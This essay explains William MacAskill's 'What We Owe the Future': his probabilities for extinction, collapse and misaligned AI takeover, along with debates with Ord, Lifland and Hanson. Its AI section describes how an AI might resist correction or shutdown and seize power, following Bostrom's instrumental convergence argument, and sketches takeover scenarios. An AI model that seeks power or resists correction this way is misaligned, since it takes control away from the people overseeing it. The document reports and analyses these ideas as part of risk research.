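# William MacAskill on extinction, collapse and AI takeover in "What We Owe the Future"

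## What probabilities did MacAskill give, and what do they measure?

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. He was teaching philosophy at Oxford when he published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. In the book, written for general readers, he argues that people alive now can affect both how long civilisation lasts and how good it will be. Much of it concerns the risks of human extinction, a collapse of civilisation, and a future controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) with the wrong goals.

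The book is based on longtermism, which MacAskill defined for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, as the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of the present day. He argues that future people matter morally, that there could be very many of them, and that people today can make their lives better. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and its population stays at its present size, about eighty trillion people are yet to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. MacAskill does not defend the stronger view that duties to future people override every other reason for action.

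MacAskill sorts the ways of helping future people into two kinds. Civilisational safeguarding lengthens civilisation's life, for example by lowering the risk of extinction. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives. City Journal's review of the book suggests picturing a graph of human existence over time, where safeguarding makes the line longer and a trajectory change moves it up or down. The philosopher Nick Beckstead coined "trajectory change" in 2013 for any very long-lasting change in the world's value. MacAskill explains in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* that he uses the term more narrowly, excluding changes in how long civilisation lasts. He compares changes by how much value they add while they last (significance), how long they last (persistence), and whether they would have happened anyway (contingency).

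The book places extinction and collapse, the subjects of chapters 5 and 6, under safeguarding. It covers AI in chapter 4, among the trajectory changes, as part of value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time. In this scheme, an AI takeover changes who runs civilisation but need not end it, because AI systems that seized power could continue it with their own aims. MacAskill leaves AI takeover out of his figure for the end of civilisation.

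### The figures in endnote 2.22

MacAskill gives few probabilities for extinction, collapse or AI takeover in the main text. Most are in one long note, endnote 2.22. They are his credences, or subjective probabilities, and "this century" means the years up to 2100.

| Event | Credence (percent) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth slows towards stagnation | 35 | This century |
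| Growth becomes faster than exponential | 30 | This century; AI is one possible cause |
| Growth continues at 2 to 4 percent a year | 25 | This century |
| A global catastrophe leaves billions dead | 10 | This century, whether or not civilisation recovers |
| End of civilisation | 0.1 to 1 | This century; extinction or a collapse that is never reversed, without AI takeover |
| Misaligned AI takeover | about 3 | This century; AI systems whose goals differ from what humans want gain control |
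| Fall to preindustrial technology | about 1 | This century, whether or not survivors rebuild |
| Recovery from such a fall | 95 or more | With today's natural resources; below 90 if the easily reached fossil fuels are gone |
| Value lock-in this century | more than 10 | Good or bad values |
| Value lock-in at any time | more than 80 | If civilisation does not end first; several value systems may share control |

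The first four rows are alternatives and add up to 100 percent. MacAskill commits only to a range of 10 to 50 percent for each, and gives the exact figures as what he would say if he had to. The remaining rows overlap with those four and with one another. A war that killed billions and sent the survivors back to preindustrial farming would count in two rows, and in a third if nobody ever rebuilt. An AI takeover is harder to place among the first four rows, since machines in control might kill billions or oversee very fast growth.

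MacAskill gives a 1 percent chance of falling back to preindustrial technology, and at most a 5 percent chance of never recovering from that. Multiplied together, these give at most a 0.05 percent chance of permanent collapse by that route, or one in two thousand. If the risk of the end of civilisation is near the top of his range, at 1 percent, nearly all of it must therefore come from extinction. He expects most of the danger to come from engineered pathogens, automated weapons (which he had no room to discuss in the book) and technology nobody yet knows of, and he places most of the risk in worlds where great powers are fighting a hot or cold war.

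AI takeover, at 3 percent, is the most likely of the listed ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future to something other than human choice. MacAskill puts the end of civilisation at 0.1 to 1 percent, so the two risks add up to between 3.1 and 4 percent, and AI takeover makes up at least three quarters of that total. Quoting only "0.1 to 1 percent" as his estimate of the danger this century therefore leaves out most of it.

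His lock-in figures cover a broader range of outcomes. They include a dictator using obedient AI to entrench his own ideology, which would not count as misaligned takeover. The 80 percent figure does not assume that a single value system wins, and neither lock-in figure is an estimate of disaster, since the values that last might be good. MacAskill says he worries much more about the lock-in of bad human values than about an AI takeover, but he gives no separate probability for bad lock-in.

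MacAskill warns that the numbers carry "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty" and that a reasonable person could hold very different ones. He also warns that many of the claims are vague, for example about what counts as "misaligned with human preferences". He wrote that he would probably disagree with several of his own credences by the time the book came out. This uncertainty inclined him to recommend building up people and resources for action decades later, over work that would be useful only if artificial general intelligence (a system able to learn as wide a range of tasks as people can) arrived soon.

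### How far he stands from Toby Ord

MacAskill's estimates can be compared with those of Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who drew him into the work that became effective altruism. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) put the existential risk this century at around one in six. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. He put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives the two estimates behind his AI figure, which are about a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future. In a February 2024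 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his main estimates and said that none had moved far.

MacAskill describes his estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pathogens as "a bit lower" than Ord's, which understates the difference. For AI, Ord's figure is 3.3 times as high. MacAskill gives no separate number for pathogens, but that risk cannot exceed his total for the end of civilisation. Ord's one in thirty for pathogens is therefore at least 3.3 times as high as MacAskill's estimate, and at least 33 times as high if MacAskill's total is 0.1 percent.

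Part of the gap comes from differences in what the two men measure. Ord's AI estimate covers a hundred years, and MacAskill's covers somewhat under eighty. Extending MacAskill's 3 percent to a full century at a constant yearly rate raises it to about 3.8 percent, which closes little of the gap. The difference in definition barely affects the pathogen estimates, because both men count extinction and permanent collapse, but it affects the totals considerably. Ord's total of one in six is four to five times MacAskill's combined 3.1 to 4 percent, but Ord includes locked-in dystopias, which MacAskill counts separately as value lock-in. If a fair share of MacAskill's "more than 10 percent" for lock-in involved terrible values, the two totals could be close.

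### Why he ranks survival below improvement

MacAskill says his biggest disagreement with Ord is about how good the future will be. According to MacAskill, Ord gives roughly even odds that a civilisation which avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries will come close to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks the odds are much lower. He puts the expected value of civilisation's continuation, averaged over all the ways it might go, above zero but below 1 percent of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. On that view, most of the possible value depends on what kind of civilisation survives, which is why he writes that trajectory changes have over a hundred times the potential upside of safeguarding.

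MacAskill (2025) put the argument in simple mathematical form in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse. *S* is the chance of surviving this century, and *F* is the value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. Removing every threat to survival adds (1 − *S*) × *F*, while making the surviving future as good as it could be adds *S* × (1 − *F*). With *S* at 80 percent and *F* at 10 percent, the first gain is 2 percent of the best feasible future and the second is 72 percent, 36 times as much. MacAskill calls a survival chance above 80 percent and a value below 10 percent "close to my views", and his 2022 figures fall within these bounds. The essays count misaligned AI takeover together with extinction as a failure to survive, whereas the book kept them apart.

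The formula also shows that MacAskill's conclusion depends more on how good he expects the future to be than on his estimate of AI risk. His 2022 figures, a 4 percent risk that includes AI takeover and a future worth 1 percent of the best, give a ratio of nearly 2,400. Raising the AI figure from 3 percent to Ord's 10 percent lowers the ratio to about 800, which hardly affects his ranking. The gap would shrink far more if he thought survivors would probably do well. Ord's numbers, a risk of one in six and a future worth about half the best, give a ratio of 5.

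The "under 1 percent" figure depends on how Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value, which is through gambles. A future is worth 1 percent of the best if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 1 percent chance of the best future and a 99 percent chance of near-term extinction. Many people will balk at such gambles, and so may doubt the figure. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, the research organisation that also published the essays, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond. It accepts that, on a common-sense view, we should never swap this future for a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better.

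Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, so one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise splendid future. If five factors each reach half their potential, the future achieves only about 3 percent of its potential value. A rich and peaceful society might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, or act on a mistaken theory of what makes a life go well, and never notice. The argument's weakness is that it depends on contested ethical views, especially on whether a much larger civilisation is correspondingly more valuable. If value has a fairly low ceiling, a decent future could already be close to it, and survival would again be the top priority.

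*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would make civilisation 5 percent worse for as long as it lasted. Bostrom's principle favours creating this government. But the gain in survival is worth 1 percent of the original future's value and the loss in quality 5 percent, so the world ends up 4 percent worse off. The principle is safe only if almost all futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this: a lasting dictator could produce almost any quality of society, and rival groups may divide the future's resources among themselves.

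A sceptic could still object that the effects of improvements made now will fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the fourth essay of the series, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, choices about institutions and values could determine much of how the very long-run future goes. But he wrote in 2022 that it is often less clear how to make progress on trajectory changes, and in *Better Futures* he calls this the strongest argument against his position. He therefore claims only that improving the future is "in the same ballpark of priority" as ensuring survival.

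## How could civilisation end, and would it recover from a collapse?

By MacAskill's estimates, human extinction accounts for at least half the risk that civilisation ends this century, because he expects the survivors of a collapse nearly always to rebuild. Chapter 5, on extinction, opens with asteroids, a threat that governments have largely dealt with. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide within a decade. Astronomers have now found over 98 percent of the asteroids big enough to threaten extinction, which are at least ten kilometres across, and see no imminent threat. In an extract from the book, MacAskill says the search cost a few hundred million dollars and cut the estimated annual risk of such an impact from about one in 200 million to less than one in 15 billion.

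Engineered pathogens worry him far more, because people are adding to the danger. In his own summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*, he says he focused most on the threat of a pandemic that could kill at least 95 percent of humanity.

### Engineered pandemics

MacAskill begins his argument with the falling cost of biotechnology. Reading and writing DNA costs a small fraction of what it did twenty years ago, a fall he compares with Moore's law, the long-running drop in the price of computing power. Cheaper tools let more laboratories, and eventually people who mean harm, do powerful research. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that synthetic biology could, at the limit, produce pathogens able to kill everyone on Earth.

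Pathogens also escape from laboratories. Foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, devastated British farming in 2001. That gave Britain strong reason to handle the virus carefully, but in 2007 it escaped from Pirbright, a site in Surrey where a research institute and a vaccine company, Merial, both worked with it. Government investigators thought Merial was the more likely source because it produced far more of the virus. The 1977 influenza pandemic may be a more serious case. Its virus closely resembled strains that had stopped circulating about twenty years earlier, so researchers suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. MacAskill found a published death toll but could not tell where the number came from.

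To estimate how often containment fails, MacAskill started from a paper by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby, who put the rate at one accidental infection a year for every 100 full-time laboratory workers. Their sample was small, and a larger one suggested a rate of one per 250, which Lipsitch agreed by email that MacAskill should use. At that rate, ten laboratories with 25 staff each would average one infection a year in total. Outbreaks are much rarer, because an infected worker may not infect anyone else.

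Some governments have made pathogens into weapons. Japan did so during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme during the Cold War. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. MacAskill cautions that scholars often regard Ken Alibek, a former Soviet official whose memoir is a well-known source on the Soviet programme, as an unreliable witness. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, al-Qaeda began its bioweapons work after reading alarming Western articles on the subject, and MacAskill admits to playing the danger down somewhat for that reason.

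This history is good evidence that containment fails and that states will build such weapons, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make a pathogen that kills nearly everybody, since nobody has. To estimate that risk, MacAskill uses forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users give probabilities for future events. He multiplied the probabilities from three questions: whether the world's population will fall by at least 10 percent within five years or less before 2100, whether engineered organisms will be the main cause if it does, and whether the fall will then exceed 95 percent. In November 2021 the product was 0.6 percent. He puts the chance that a plane will crash at less than one in a million, so the forecast risk is over 6,000 times as high.

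The forecast does not measure extinction. If 95 percent of people died, about 400 million would remain, and MacAskill expects that far smaller groups would recover. The extinction risk it implies is therefore below 0.6 percent, which is consistent with his own range but well below Ord's one in thirty. Forecasters also get little practice at such questions, and most will not live to see their answers for 2100 scored.

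Killing the last few percent would also be difficult. Alexander's review recounts MacAskill's point that countries would close their borders, and that somewhere like New Zealand might hold out until the disease had run its course elsewhere. This defence works only if people notice the outbreak in time. MacAskill therefore favours constant screening of wastewater for unfamiliar viruses and bacteria. He is also enthusiastic about far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air in occupied rooms. He thinks a malicious biologist might be unable to engineer a microbe that resists it, because the light acts physically on any microbe. The danger may meanwhile have grown. In 80,000 Hours' interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the biologist Kevin Esvelt discusses how AI could help people who want to bring civilisation down.

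If humans died out, another species might build a civilisation. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about 6 to 12 million years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another 0.8 to 2 billion years. But astronomers see no sign of life elsewhere, which suggests that at least one step on the way to a technological civilisation is extremely unlikely. A successor species is plausible if that step came early in evolution, before there were apes, but if it came later, human extinction would probably end civilisation on Earth for good.

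### War between great powers

A war between great powers could kill billions of people and would make other catastrophes more likely. Governments that fear one another fund weapons they would otherwise not develop, and they hide their accidents. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet bioweapons facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Rivals are also less likely to share warnings about a new disease or to agree on limits for a dangerous technology.

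Great powers have not fought a major war against one another since 1945, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "Long Peace". To judge how surprising this is, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that if the chance of such a war is 2 percent every year, the chance of seventy peaceful years in a row is 0.98 to the 70th power, or 24 percent. At the same rate, the chance of a war between 2022 and 2100 is about four in five.

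The long peace is still some evidence that the risk has fallen. If the yearly chance were 0.5 percent, seventy peaceful years would have a 70 percent chance of happening, about three times the chance under the higher rate. But someone who began undecided between the two rates should still give the higher one about a one-in-four chance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has compiled a list of at least 25 nuclear close calls during the Cold War.

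MacAskill is especially worried about the coming decades because China and India are growing stronger relative to the United States. Some scholars find that as many as half of past shifts in power between leading states led to war. Others think that future shifts may be safer, or that the danger comes from two states being equally strong, however they became so. Wars between states almost always involve neighbours, and territory is the most likely cause. China and India both have nuclear weapons, and they share a disputed border where at least twenty soldiers died when their troops clashed in 2020. The next war could also be deadlier than any before it. The historian Ian Morris estimates that humanity's capacity to wage war grew by a factor of 50 to 100 during the twentieth century.

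### Collapse and recovery

The death toll of a nuclear war would depend heavily on its effect on the climate. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher whose work MacAskill draws on, estimated in 2019 that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would directly kill 51 million people. Smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", though scientists disagree about how severe it would be. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites estimates of more than five billion casualties. MacAskill still expects some places to survive. Australia produces about six times the calories its people eat, and New Zealand four times, and both should escape the worst of the cold.

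He also doubts that climate change could end civilisation. Burning all the recoverable fossil fuels would release about three trillion tonnes of carbon. His notes to What We Owe the Future give a best estimate of 1.65 degrees of warming per trillion tonnes, plus 25% more warming from other greenhouse gases, which comes to about 6 degrees. In one model, low-lying clouds could then break up, adding about 8 degrees more. MacAskill says that even 15 degrees of warming would leave North America, Europe and China below the temperatures that kill the main crops.

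Kemp calls the assessments by MacAskill and Ord the least convincing so far. He quotes MacAskill's remark that it is "hard to see" how extreme warming could lead "directly" to collapse. Kemp thinks the indirect routes are the important ones, since heat and drought can cause food shortages and conflict, which weaken governments. The Maya city of Caracol got through one drought with few signs of breakdown, but a similar drought later coincided with a lasting crisis, when the city was already suffering from war and inequality. MacAskill does say in a note that warming might make war more likely, but he calls the evidence very controversial. The temperature limits of crops cannot settle this disagreement because they don't account for how governments and armies would behave.

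If a catastrophe did destroy industrial society, the obvious precedent would be the fall of Rome, although that collapse was regional and civilisation carried on elsewhere. The city's own recovery was discouragingly slow. Rome had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD, and after its fall it did not reach that number again until the 1930s. But the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the empire's fall helped Europe to industrialise by leaving it divided into competing states.

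Larger disasters have done less lasting damage than one might expect. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, and about a tenth of humanity. Europe's population recovered within two centuries, and wages more than doubled in the century after the plague, perhaps because each survivor had more land. MacAskill's most striking example is Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings. Some areas had electricity again within a day, a streetcar line was running within three days, and by 1955 the population had passed its pre-war level.

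In his notes, MacAskill admits that he picked these examples because recovery was fast. Parts of Hiroshima stayed in ruins for years. The Bank of Japan's branch reopened within two days, but fire had destroyed most of its account records, and staff paid out money on trust. The rest of Japan could also still send Hiroshima food, engineers and money, but no such help would come after a global collapse.

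MacAskill therefore imagines a much worse case, in which 99 percent of people die. About 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, they would have tools, buildings to salvage and books. Some would be engineers, chemists or farmers. They would also inherit crops bred over thousands of years to be far more productive than their wild ancestors. Even if a nuclear war destroyed every library in the nuclear powers and their allies, at least 230,000 libraries would survive elsewhere.

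Matthew van der Merwe, a researcher who commented on the book, pointed out a flaw in the comparison with 2500 BC. MacAskill illustrates it by saying that he was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six, but would die if he shrank to that weight now. Survivors of a catastrophe would be left with the remains of a system built for eight billion people, without the institutions and habits of a population that had always been small.

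Isolated groups can also lose skills. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and catching fish. The population might also grow slowly. At the average rate from 10,000 BC to AD 1700, about 0.04 percent a year, 80 million people would need about 11,500 years to become eight billion, compared with about 460 years at 1 percent a year. If families stayed small, as they now are in most rich countries, the population might not grow back at all, and there would be fewer people to rediscover lost techniques.

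Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead to extinction and calls her work a first step. She considered a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and the climate intact, a nuclear winter that kills 90 percent, and a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99 percent and leaves 800,000 people alive. She told 80,000 Hours that she struggled to find a plausible path from nuclear war to extinction. Her study is not independent support for MacAskill, because the Forethought Foundation, which he directed, paid for it and he gave guidance on the larger project.

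### Coal and a second industrial revolution

Rebuilding industry may be harder than feeding the survivors. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and MacAskill concedes that nobody knows whether other societies would have industrialised on their own. He still expects survivors to reindustrialise, because they would know it was possible and have examples of the machines.

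His main worry is fuel. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. The coal made iron cheaper to produce, and workshops used iron and steam power to build more engines. Engineers learned to make efficient engines only after building many inefficient ones, which burned a lot of coal. Charcoal, made from wood, can replace coal in some uses, and Brazil's steel industry runs partly on it. But a society starting again might never develop engines efficient enough to run on charcoal.

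Miners have already taken much of the coal near the surface, which people can dig up without modern machinery, but plenty remains for now. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming holds more than half as much energy as the world used between 1800 and 1850. In 2010 the world's surface reserves held about 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than all the fossil energy people burned from 1800 to 1980. That might be enough to industrialise once more, but probably not twice. MacAskill gives this as a reason, besides climate change, to leave coal in the ground. He doubts that cheap solar power will be enough to keep it there, because about 27 percent of emissions come from uses that are hard to replace, such as making steel and cement.

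Using up easily accessible fossil fuels would at least double MacAskill's estimate of the risk of permanent collapse. He puts the risk this century at no more than one in two thousand, assuming that survivors have today's natural resources. Without those fuels, he puts the chance of recovery below 90 percent, which raises the risk above one in a thousand. The higher figure applies mainly to later centuries, since a collapse in the next few decades would leave survivors most of today's surface coal.

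One collapse would also be a reason to expect another. MacAskill imagines someone who is 90 percent sure that a civilisation at our level of technology has a 1 percent chance of collapsing within a century, and 10 percent sure that the chance is 40 percent. Overall, this person puts the chance of collapse at about 5 percent. If civilisation does collapse, they would use Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) to raise their confidence in the 40 percent estimate from 10 to 82 percent. They would then put the chance that the rebuilt civilisation collapses too at about 33 percent. MacAskill says realistic starting beliefs would produce a smaller jump.

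### Would recovery be enough?

Regaining industrial technology would bring back the weapons that could destroy civilisation again. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that each attempt to get through this dangerous period would take longer than the last, because earlier civilisations would have used up the best resources. Arepo, who writes under a pseudonym, defines success as humanity settling other stars, and assumes a constant yearly risk *r* of collapse over the *N* years until then. The chance of success is (1 − *r*) to the power *N*. If *r* is 0.3 percent and our civilisation has 75 years left of a 155-year dangerous period, its chance is 80 percent. If scarcer resources made progress four times slower, the next civilisation would need 620 years and have a 16 percent chance. A collapse would therefore cut humanity's chance of success by four fifths, even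 if the survivors were certain to recover.

The result depends on the factor of four, and Arepo admits that nobody can estimate this number even roughly. With no slowdown, the second civilisation's chance would be 63 percent, lower than ours only because it would have to live through the full 155 years. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rebuilding might be easier the second time, because survivors could salvage metal and other refined materials. Arepo replies that much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years. Knowledge could last longer if people kept copying it, and MacAskill's case for recovery relies heavily on this. Whether a second attempt would be harder thus depends on how quickly it began, which is a good reason to store seeds, tools and technical manuals now.

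Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, raises a different objection in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on the chapter. He agrees that a catastrophe would be unlikely to lead to extinction or permanent collapse, though he rules out neither. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. If 95 percent of collapses end in recovery, as MacAskill's own numbers imply, the recovered civilisations need only be a little over 5 percent worse on average than ours would have been for as much value to be lost as in the 5 percent that never recover. Recovered societies could also turn out better, as Scheidel's account of Rome suggests, so the size of this loss is unknown. But MacAskill ranks the quality of the future above its length, and by that standard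 the chance of recovery is an incomplete measure of the harm a collapse would do.

The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that the coal problem will ever arise, because he expects AI to transform the world long before people use up the surface coal. Arepo accepts that the supply of resources for a second attempt hardly matters if artificial general intelligence arrives within little more than a decade and either kills everyone or solves humanity's other problems. The supply would still matter if AI caused a collapse that people survived, for example by setting off a nuclear war, or if progress in AI stalled. In 2022 MacAskill thought economic stagnation was the most likely course for this century, at 35 percent, and in a stagnant world people might keep burning coal for generations. Someone who thinks stagnation is much less likely has less reason to save coal for the survivors of a collapse.

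## How does the book treat a takeover by AI?

MacAskill treats AI takeover under value lock-in because civilisation would carry on under new control. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that this would be true even if a misaligned AI killed everyone. He groups AI safety with efforts to improve the values that guide the future, such as the campaign to abolish slavery.

The book leaves AI out of its chapter on extinction, though AI would belong there if judged by human deaths. In the same interview, MacAskill gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill people rather than just take power from them. Half of his 3 percent for takeover is 1.5 percent, which is more than the 0.1 to 1 percent he gives to all the other ways civilisation might end this century. If he meant killing everyone, then by his own estimates AI is the most likely cause of human extinction.

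### How AI could make values permanent

MacAskill's argument for lock-in starts with economic growth. The world economy barely grew for most of human history. It grew by about 0.1 percent a year in the agricultural era, and by more than 2 percent only in the last hundred years, so growth has accelerated before. He describes two ways AGI could cause another acceleration. A country could build more and more AI workers, and its economy would grow as fast as it could build them. The economist William Nordhaus found that if these workers also kept improving, growth would accelerate until it reached physical limits. AI could also do research, which would speed up the discoveries that make economies more productive.

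These results come from economic models, and MacAskill lists the main uncertainties in his notes to What We Owe The Future. New ideas may become harder to find, and AI may be a poor substitute for some of what an economy needs. A shortage of even one essential input could hold back growth, however many AI workers there were.

If growth did accelerate, whoever led in AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. MacAskill thinks a private company might gain the kind of power the East India Company had when it ruled large parts of India. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, said in 1951 that "there would be no question of the machines dying". Power based on AI could also last much longer, because software does not age and people can copy it exactly.

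People could use AI to extend their values by building AI agents that share their goals, programming an AGI to bring about a particular future, or uploading their own minds to computers. In his 2025 essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill explains how a dominant world power could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, put the AGI in charge of the army and police, and store copies of it in several places. It could reload the original AGI from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals.

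MacAskill's main historical precedent is Confucianism, one of many rival schools of thought in ancient China. The Qin dynasty burned books and executed scholars, but Confucianism later became the official philosophy and shaped Chinese government for over a thousand years. An early draft also cited statistical studies of how long past events affect a society. After critics attacked the methods of such studies, MacAskill commissioned a review of some of the main papers and removed the findings.

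In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, companies and nations can last for centuries, yet their values change. Immortal AI systems could also compete with one another indefinitely. Hanson concludes that lock-in of this kind requires a single power that keeps its values and defeats all its rivals. He thinks the only scenario in the book that might produce such a power is Bostrom's, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he considers it unlikely.

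Reloading an unchanged original would largely answer Hanson's point about drift, since no city or company can bring back its founders to check on their successors. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve complex values, and institutions that pursue them, for at least millions of years. MacAskill cites an earlier version of their work in the book. But his argument also requires someone to gain a secure hold on power, and technical feasibility does not show how likely that is. The argument in his 2025 essay requires less, because individual countries could lock in values within their own borders or sign treaties that AI systems would enforce.

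### Bad human values or misaligned AI?

Lock-in could go badly in two ways, depending on whether people can control AI. If they can, they might use it to make bad values permanent. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that the emperor Nero or Caligula had developed AGI. Romans kept slaves and watched people kill each other for entertainment, so he would fear for the future in that case even if the AI did exactly as it was told. He thinks modern values are better than Roman ones but still far from the best. For instance, the law treats AI models as property, and if digital minds become conscious, their owners might go on treating them as property forever.

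If people cannot control AI, a misaligned system might take power. MacAskill takes the argument for this danger from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and from earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A capable AI with almost any long-term goal is more likely to succeed if it has money, computing power and influence. It will fail if people switch it off or change its goal, because it will then stop pursuing the original one. An AI that plans well therefore has reasons to gain power and resist correction. Bostrom calls this the "instrumental convergence thesis". MacAskill's notes cite a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might seize all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

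In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all humans combined. MacAskill adds that the change could be slower, and that many AI systems might take over together. The argument gives a reason to expect that a misaligned AI that is capable enough and plans towards goals would seek power. It doesn't establish how likely people are to build such an AI, or whether they could stop it.

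The two dangers call for different work. If developers learn to set an AI's goals reliably, which goals they choose matters most. If they don't, improving human values will do little good. In her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Kelsey Piper writes that MacAskill thinks people are much more likely to give AI the wrong goals than to lose control of it, and that most effective altruists working on AI disagree with him. She points out that current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody programmed directly and nobody fully understands.

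MacAskill discusses the entrenchment of human values before he discusses AI takeover. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland calls this a mistake of emphasis, because nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. MacAskill's notes mention training AI to copy what people do or to infer what they were trying to achieve. But he gives no evidence that these methods would work on systems more capable than people, and his view that bad human values are the greater worry depends partly on them working.

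### Which civilisation continues?

MacAskill writes that the transition to advanced AI will settle "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". On this view, human extinction is bad in the long run if the future would have been better than nothing, whereas an AI takeover is bad only if the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. He told 80,000 Hours that if an AI filled the world with paperclips, it would matter a great deal whether the paperclips were happy or unhappy.

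MacAskill admits that he cannot always make this comparison. In endnote 4.83 he imagines a society of AIs that reason about morality and remain willing to change their minds. He says he is "clueless about whether to expect better or worse results" from such a society than from one tied to human values. But a takeover would be unlikely to produce such a society. According to the argument he takes from Bostrom and Omohundro, AI systems would seize power partly to stop anyone changing their goals, so they would probably not be open-minded about those goals afterwards.

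Lifland accepts that a takeover need not kill everyone but thinks this hardly matters. He is 90 percent confident that more than 90 percent of misaligned takeovers would cause extinction or have practically the same effect by destroying humanity's potential. He also thinks the resulting civilisation is at least 95 percent likely to be bad, because an AI could have any of a vast range of values, and a world optimised for most of them would contain almost nothing people care about.

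The two positions are closer than they look. If a human future is worth *H*, an AI future *A*, and an empty world zero, then extinction loses *H* and a takeover loses *H* − *A*. If Lifland is right that *A* is usually close to zero, the two losses are nearly equal, and MacAskill could accept this while still calling the takeover a trajectory change. If the AI civilisation contained more suffering than happiness, *A* would be negative and the takeover would be worse than extinction.

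How much a small positive *A* matters depends on how good the human future would have been. If an AI civilisation is worth 0.5 percent of the best feasible future and humans would have achieved 50 percent, losing control to the AI is 99 percent as bad as extinction. If humans would have achieved only 1 percent, the top of MacAskill's range for the expected value of civilisation's continuation, losing control is half as bad as extinction. With the human future still at 1 percent, a takeover leading to an AI civilisation worth 2 percent would be an improvement by this measure. MacAskill's low expectations for the future make his distinction more important than it would be for someone as hopeful as Ord.

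Lifland's argument is weakest where he treats an AI's values as if they could fall anywhere in that vast range. Developers train AI partly on human examples and feedback, so some human values might survive even in a system that took over. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that an AI's character could affect how good the world would be after a takeover (*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, 2026). But an AI that killed people or took away their power would have shown that it cared little about them, which supports Lifland's pessimism about most cases.

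MacAskill's 2025 essay weakens the contrast between AI takeover and extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. These estimates leave at most a 25 percent chance that it would stay empty, so extinction, too, would mostly affect who runs the future.

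### The forecasts available in 2022

In 2017 a few people MacAskill respected gave even odds of human-level AI within five years. He looked into their arguments and was not convinced, but the questions they raised helped lead him to write the book.

The most detailed forecast MacAskill could cite in 2022 was one that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had made two years earlier. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could increase economic growth tenfold, to between 20 and 30 percent a year. She used several comparisons with biology, including the size of the human brain and all the computation that animals performed during evolution. Her best guess was a 50 percent chance of such an AI by about 2050, and 12 to 17 percent by 2036. More conservative assumptions moved the 50 percent date to 2090, and more aggressive ones to 2040. MacAskill warned that the 2050 date depended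 on how much weight she gave each comparison.

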